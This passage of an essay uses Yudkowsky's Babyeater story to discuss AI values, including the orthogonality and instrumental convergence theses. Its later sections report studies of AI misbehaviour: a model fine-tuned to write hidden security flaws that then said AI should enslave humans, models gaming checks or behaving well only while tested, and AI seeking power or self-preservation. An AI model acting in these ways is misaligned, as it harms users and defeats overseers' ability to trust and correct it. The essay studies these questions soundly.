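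Yudkowsky gave a reason for his prediction. He thought Hollerith could have arrived at his position only by adopting an unusual series of abstract moral beliefs, any of which could have been different. The Babyeaters came to theirs through emotions that their whole species shares, so the same reasoning doesn't suggest that they would change. This argument is a better basis for a prediction than the plot of a novella, but it doesn't justify a figure as precise as 95 per cent.

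Realists can also go beyond stipulation and offer an argument that they expect to work. A commenter on *Alienation and meta-ethics* suggests that even Clippy, the machine that wants only paperclips, might be open to reason if it had a moral theory. One could ask whether it would want to be in pain. Perhaps any rational agent who accepted that moral rules apply to everyone alike would end up with reasonable views. The Babyeaters do have a moral theory, but they could accept that moral rules apply to everyone alike and still defend eating children. Each adult was once a child in the pen, and it could sincerely say that the tribe would have been right to eat it. R. M. Hare worried about a similar figure, the fanatic who accepts that others should kill him if he turns out to belong to the group he persecutes.

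This exchange is more useful than either version of the story because readers can examine the argument and the reply. But their agreement isn't a good test of what would persuade a Babyeater, since human readers were already against eating children.

The burden of proof depends on how much someone claims. Someone who says that every wise species would reject the winnowing needs a reason that covers all of them, and the claim that the Babyeaters would never reject it needs a reason too. Saying that nobody has yet shown that the Babyeaters would reject it requires much less evidence. The conclusion of the Babyeater argument, that neither evolution nor intelligence guarantees a shared morality, is a stronger claim than that, and the story can't rule out a guarantee that nobody has found.

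Akon doesn't need to exclude it either. To decide whether to wait for the Babyeaters to reform, he needs to estimate how likely they are to do so and how many children will die in the meantime. He would probably learn more from sending them one good argument and reading their reply than from any theory of what ideal reasoners would believe.

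## From alien species to AI and the orthogonality thesis

*The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* takes place in a future "where AI never worked", but its aliens bear on Yudkowsky's main concern in 2009, which was what goals intelligent machines would have. If a species that evolved, raised children and acted in good faith toward strangers could still value the winnowing, a highly intelligent machine might value something worse.

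Philosophers now call the general claim behind this thought the orthogonality thesis, a name coined three years after the story appeared. Orthogonal lines meet at right angles, so a point can move along one without moving along the other.

### Any goal with any intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals (terminal values) on the other. The orthogonality thesis holds that nearly every point on the graph is a possible agent, so a mind of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. A superintelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

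Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays could be very intelligent in this sense, even if he is irrational in some deeper one. This narrow definition makes the thesis compatible with moral realism, because there could be moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, and a machine could still plan very well while lacking whatever it takes to understand them. Bostrom also doesn't need Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate without a desire. Even if some beliefs can, other desires might overpower them, or a mind might become very intelligent without ever forming them.

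In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis but says it is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that tried to pursue it. Armstrong sets such goals aside and argues that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any other goal.

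Armstrong asks separately whether such agents could exist and whether humans could build them. To show that they could exist, he starts with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximizes whatever reward signal it receives. AIXI would work equally hard for paperclips or medicine, but no real computer could run it. He therefore imagines an agent that has AIXI's unlimited resources and uses them to design the best agent for its goal that could run in our universe. Anyone who denies the thesis has to name a goal for which even this designer would fail. They must also hold that no alien society could build an intelligent agent with that goal, and that no evolutionary pressure could produce one.

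A real species of Babyeaters would refute anyone who thought that no intelligent species could have the goal of eating its sentient young. But it would fill in only one point on Bostrom's graph, and an invented species doesn't fill in any. Armstrong's argument about a designer supports the thesis better because it covers many goals at once. Its weakness is that AIXI pursues a signal, so it might tamper with the sensor instead of making paperclips, and a sceptic could doubt that it had ever wanted paperclips.

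Armstrong is more cautious about what humans could build, and says his arguments make the thesis more likely without proving it. He begins with the range of human goals, which runs from saints to serial killers, and suggests ways to extend it. For example, one part of a program could threaten to erase the rest unless it obeyed. He then considers the rival view that every superintelligence humans design would end up with one of a few goals. This would mean that even designers who knew about the effect and did everything they could to prevent it would fail. He repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

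### Objections to the thesis

Some philosophers think an intelligent machine would have to be moral. Armstrong cites A. Kornai, who builds on Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978). Gewirth argued that every agent needs freedom and well-being to act, so it must claim a right to them and, to be consistent, grant the same right to all other agents. This resembles Korsgaard's argument about the pleading child and has the same weakness. A machine can need electricity, and plan cleverly to get it, without claiming a right to it.

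Realists who think reason can detect goodness should expect clever machines to detect it too, which is one horn of Carlsmith's dilemma. They can still accept Bostrom's thesis if they add that a machine might be clever without having that kind of reason, but the thesis then becomes a claim about planning ability. In "Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality" (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the usual argument for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. It means general intelligence in the premise that machines will surpass us, but mere skill at planning in the premise that their goals could be anything. A machine with general intelligence could also think about whether its goals were worth having.

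Jessica Taylor's "The Obliqueness Thesis" (2024) argues that intelligence influences a mind's goals without fully determining them. A mind states its goals using its own concepts, and learning changes those concepts. The Babyeaters' ancestors could value eating children without asking what a child is, but their descendants face that question when the Superhappies offer to make the children insentient until after the hunt. Any answer will make their goal more exact. Taylor's argument gives reason to doubt that a mind could become vastly more intelligent while keeping exactly the same values, but no reason to expect that the new values would be kinder.

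Bostrom and Armstrong both rely on the idea that an intelligent agent will protect its final goals, because it is less likely to achieve them if it stops having them. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler challenge this in "A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence" (2025). They argue that rationality about means requires an agent to pursue the goals it has but doesn't forbid it to drop one, because once it has dropped the goal, it isn't failing at anything it still wants. If they are right, intelligence alone gives the Babyeaters no reason to keep the winnowing, though it also gives them no reason to take up mercy.

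### Possible minds and likely minds

Yudkowsky had described the range of possible minds in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008). The essay starts with ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria, because evolution rarely alters a part on which many others depend. Two AI designs need not share any such parts, so they could be less alike than a person and a petunia, which do. Bostrom makes the same point by comparing Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, with Benny Hill, the slapstick comedian. Their brains are almost indistinguishable, and their minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds, even though the two seem very different to us.

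*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats every mind as a piece of software and shows that there are infinitely many. In an infinite collection, the fraction of minds that are human-like depends on how we weight them, so we can't conclude from this alone that the fraction is tiny or that an AI will almost certainly fall outside it. For example, half of the whole numbers seem to be even. But if we list them with two odd numbers before each even one, as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, every number still appears, yet only about a third of any long stretch is even.

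When people build minds, how likely each kind is depends on what the builders aim for and how they tend to miss. A commenter on MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General* (2012) made a similar distinction. Possible AIs outnumber evolved intelligences, which outnumber human ones, but the commenter wanted to know about the AIs that a civilization like ours could invent in the near future. That set might be quite small.

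Neither Bostrom nor Armstrong, who both defend the orthogonality thesis, claims that it describes the AIs people will actually build. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the thesis concerns logical possibility and doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal, including a humane one. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on his later book, also notes how much depends on the words "could be" in the supposition that a superintelligence could be programmed with stable, overwhelming goals. Armstrong expects a specific team to build the first AIs, using specific methods and aiming at a narrow target. For such a team, he writes, the relevance of the thesis is "mainly limited to a warning" that intelligence won't supply good goals by itself.

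Predicting what a machine will want therefore takes more than the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom suggests looking at its designers' intentions and skill or, if it is a digital copy of someone's brain, at that person. He also argues that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, because these are useful to almost any agent. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. In an essay that follows the one on deep atheism, Carlsmith takes the danger of power-seeking AI seriously, but thinks the claim that AIs will converge strongly on bad kinds of power-seeking is among the weaker parts of the case for AI risk.

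Instrumental convergence also explains why the Babyeaters look so promising at first contact. Science, starships and peace between tribes are useful whether one wants to save children or eat them. Akon's crew saw that the Babyeaters shared these achievements with humans before it learned what their goals were.

### "Value is Fragile"

The post *Value is Fragile* came just before the story, according to the running order in *[SEQ RERUN] The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*. In it, Yudkowsky claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that reliably inherits human morals in detail. He calls value fragile because leaving out a single part can ruin the rest. For example, a mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever.

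He imagines an objector who can easily picture a galactic civilization of beings nothing like us, who find great value and interest in their own goals. The objector is content to let them have the future. The Babyeaters seem almost designed to answer this objector, because they fit that description and one of the goals they value is the winnowing.

The Babyeaters are also an awkward example for Yudkowsky. They have inherited nothing from human morals, yet they have friendship, honour, science and literature, which most people would consider valuable. If these things are valuable, a future can contain things of worth without any inheritance from us, because evolution has produced some of the same values twice. Yudkowsky could reply that the children's suffering outweighs everything else, which makes the Babyeaters' future bad rather than empty, or that a machine would lack the evolutionary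 history that gave the Babyeaters their honour. The second reply may be right, but the danger from AI would then depend on machines being less like us than the Babyeaters are.

### Babyeaters or paperclips

In the comments on the first chapter, Carl Shulman, the same Carl who criticized the aliens' biology, said that the Babyeaters weren't that bad and that he would rather have their world than paperclips. Yudkowsky asked whether Shulman still thought so after reading about the children slowly dying in their parents' stomachs. "I'd take the paperclips," Yudkowsky wrote, provided that the machine making them wasn't running simulations of sentient beings.

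A little arithmetic shows what they disagreed about. For each Babyeater who grows up, 99 die, and each takes about a month, so every adult life comes with more than eight years of dying. Let v be the worth of one adult's life and s the badness of one winnowed child's life and death. If a universe of paperclips is worth nothing either way, the Babyeater world is better only if

v > 99 × s

Shulman didn't say how he weighed them, but his preference implies either that a Babyeater adult's life is worth a great deal or that something besides welfare counts. Another reader said it depended on "the parameter values", which seems right but incomplete.

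Richard Hollerith thought a region of paperclips might evolve into something interesting after billions of years, so he stipulated that the machine would stay to guard them. Then he replaced the paperclips with supermassive black holes, from which nothing interesting could ever come. Yudkowsky said he would choose the black holes, "of course". Hollerith had expected this answer but was still shocked. He compared suffering to a bad cold, which is gone one morning and leaves the future as bright as before, whereas the black holes would last until the end of time.

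A reader posting as Unknown said they would much rather have Babyeaters exist, or even be one, than have the black holes or the paperclips. Unknown thought this suggested that human morality is less unified than Yudkowsky believed, and added that the other possibility was "just that I'm not human". Another reader, Anna, was less sure. She found it hard to grasp the Babyeaters' suffering, or the richness of their lives, as more than a statistic, and asked whether Unknown and Yudkowsky would still disagree if they knew more.

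Someone later tried to trap Yudkowsky with a hypothetical question. If he preferred paperclips to a universe with both humans and Babyeaters, and the Babyeater captain agreed, would he press a button to exterminate humanity? But Yudkowsky had compared paperclips only with a Babyeater world. A universe that also contained flourishing humans might be worth keeping even if the Babyeaters' part of it was worse than nothing.

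So "alien values" can describe both a society full of love and agony and a universe in which nobody feels anything. Carlsmith describes a simplified picture, which he associates with Yudkowsky, in which an agent is just a "heart" (its values) and some amount of "oomph" (its power to get what it wants). In that picture, humans, Babyeaters and paperclip machines all compete for power, and we fear the machine only because its values are unlike ours. Carlsmith thinks a true abstraction can still hide what is at stake. This one leaves out whether anyone is conscious, which is what Yudkowsky cared about when he excluded sentient simulations.

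### From evolved minds to designed ones

The argument from the Babyeaters to AI is that if evolved, social, child-rearing minds can differ from us this much, designed minds can differ more. Bostrom gives a reason to think so, though he doesn't mention the Babyeaters. An evolved alien would probably have motives related to food, injury, predators and offspring, and a social one might also resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. The Babyeaters have most of these motives. An artificial mind need not have any of them, and Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build one with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values.

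As a claim about what is possible, the inference is sound. Let d be the distance between a mind's values and ours, however one measures it. If designers could in principle copy any evolved mind, the evolved minds are a subset of the designable ones, and a larger set can't have a smaller maximum:

max d (designable minds) ≥ max d (evolved minds)

Even if designers can build a wider range of minds than evolution produces, the average AI could still be closer to human values than the average alien. Suppose evolved species lie between 3 and 7 on a scale of distance from human values, with an average of 5. Designers could build anything from 0 to 10, but they aim for 0 and usually land between 1 and 3. The strangest mind they could build would be further from us than any alien, but the one they probably will build would be closer. Anyone arguing that AI will be stranger than the Babyeaters has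 to show that designers will miss their target by a wide margin. The Babyeaters evolved, so they provide no evidence about how accurate designers will be.

Carlsmith thinks a general attitude of distrust makes the inference feel natural. In his reading, Yudkowsky distrusts both "bare intelligence" and nature because neither is on our side by default. Carlsmith also points out that a person who follows the evidence can come to trust something, such as a parent or an institution, after seeing how it behaves. The same would apply to a method of training AI.

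In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that designers are bad at giving AI the goals they intend. The book includes a parable about birdlike aliens who feel strongly that a nest should hold a correct number of stones. The correct numbers are primes, as they were for the pebble-sorters, and the birds discuss whether beings from elsewhere would care about them too. Unlike the Babyeaters, the birds harm nobody by following this value, so a reader can consider whether it is universal without being distracted by horror. But the birds are also fictional, so they are no better as evidence than the Babyeaters.

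The book bases its case that AI will go wrong on real history. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but it produced people who enjoy sweet food and sex, and who later invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. Developers similarly reward an AI for good results rather than writing its goals line by line, so it may acquire drives that merely accompanied those results during training.

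William MacAskill objected to this comparison in a review when the book came out. Developers can watch an AI in many different situations, including ones designed to expose bad behaviour. They can also shape it much more precisely than evolution shaped us, and can partly inspect its workings. Evolution lacked these advantages with humans and with the Babyeaters, whose ancestors were selected only for leaving surviving young. His objection is a good reason not to use evolution to forecast how AI will turn out, but it is less reassuring about machines clever enough to recognize a test and behave well until it is over.

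### Minds trained on human text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, most of which goes back to human writers. In one common method, people then compare pairs of the model's replies, and a second program learns to give each reply a score r, so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores two points more than B, the program predicts that people will prefer A about 88 per cent of the time. Developers then adjust the language model to increase

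average score − β × (distance from the earlier model)

where β sets how strongly they discourage it from drifting away from what it had already learned. The first term pulls the model towards human approval, and the second keeps it near a model made largely from human text. Nothing similar pulled the Babyeaters' ancestors towards human values, so there is some reason to expect such a system to resemble us more than they do.

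But the story also contains a warning about learning from text. Akon's crew came to understand the Babyeaters' values by reading their archive, but didn't come to share them. Likewise, an AI could learn from human text what people think is right without caring about it. The comparison is imperfect because the crew already had values when it opened the archive, while a language model starts with none and may build whatever it has in place of values from the text itself. Human approval is also an imperfect training target, since people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a true one. Developers now also train models heavily on programming and mathematics problems that a computer can mark, and they reward whatever passes the check.

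Experiments provide some evidence of what this training produces. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code about 20 per cent of the time, including suggestions that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to these questions. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class, the effect disappeared.

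Yudkowsky said he would not have predicted this result, and called it possibly the best AI news of the year so far. He thought it suggested that good things, from kindness to secure code, were becoming linked in the model, so that changing one would change the others. If so, the goals and skills of today's models don't vary as independently as they do on Bostrom's graph. Yet a small amount of training turned a helpful model into a nasty one that was still a competent programmer, which is what one would expect if intelligence doesn't guarantee good values. The model also talked like a film villain, a recognizably human kind of nastiness that a paperclip maximizer would have no reason to show.

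Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for convergence more directly in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked many language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then tested how well a single scale of value accounted for each model's choices. Larger models chose more consistently, and more capable models had more similar values. Some of these values were unattractive. GPT-4o, for instance, valued lives in some countries more than lives in others. Forced choices may exaggerate such preferences, because a model with no settled view still has to choose.

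Agreement between capable models is weak evidence that intelligence leads to shared values, because developers train these models on much the same text by much the same methods. Agreement between neighbouring human societies is weak evidence for a similar reason. A better test would compare capable models that had learned from very different material, ideally including one trained on the Babyeaters' archive.

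An AI that inherits human values might not keep them, either. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad point out that some philosophical arguments, such as Street's, call many of our values into question because of how they evolved. An AI that took such an argument seriously might revise its values drastically. They conclude that a method of giving AI human values is incomplete if it can't cope with these arguments, and suspect that a system the arguments could derail would be vulnerable to other failures too. Yudkowsky's readers worried that no argument would ever move the Babyeaters, but with an AI that starts out sharing our values, there is also the worry that an argument would lead it to abandon them.
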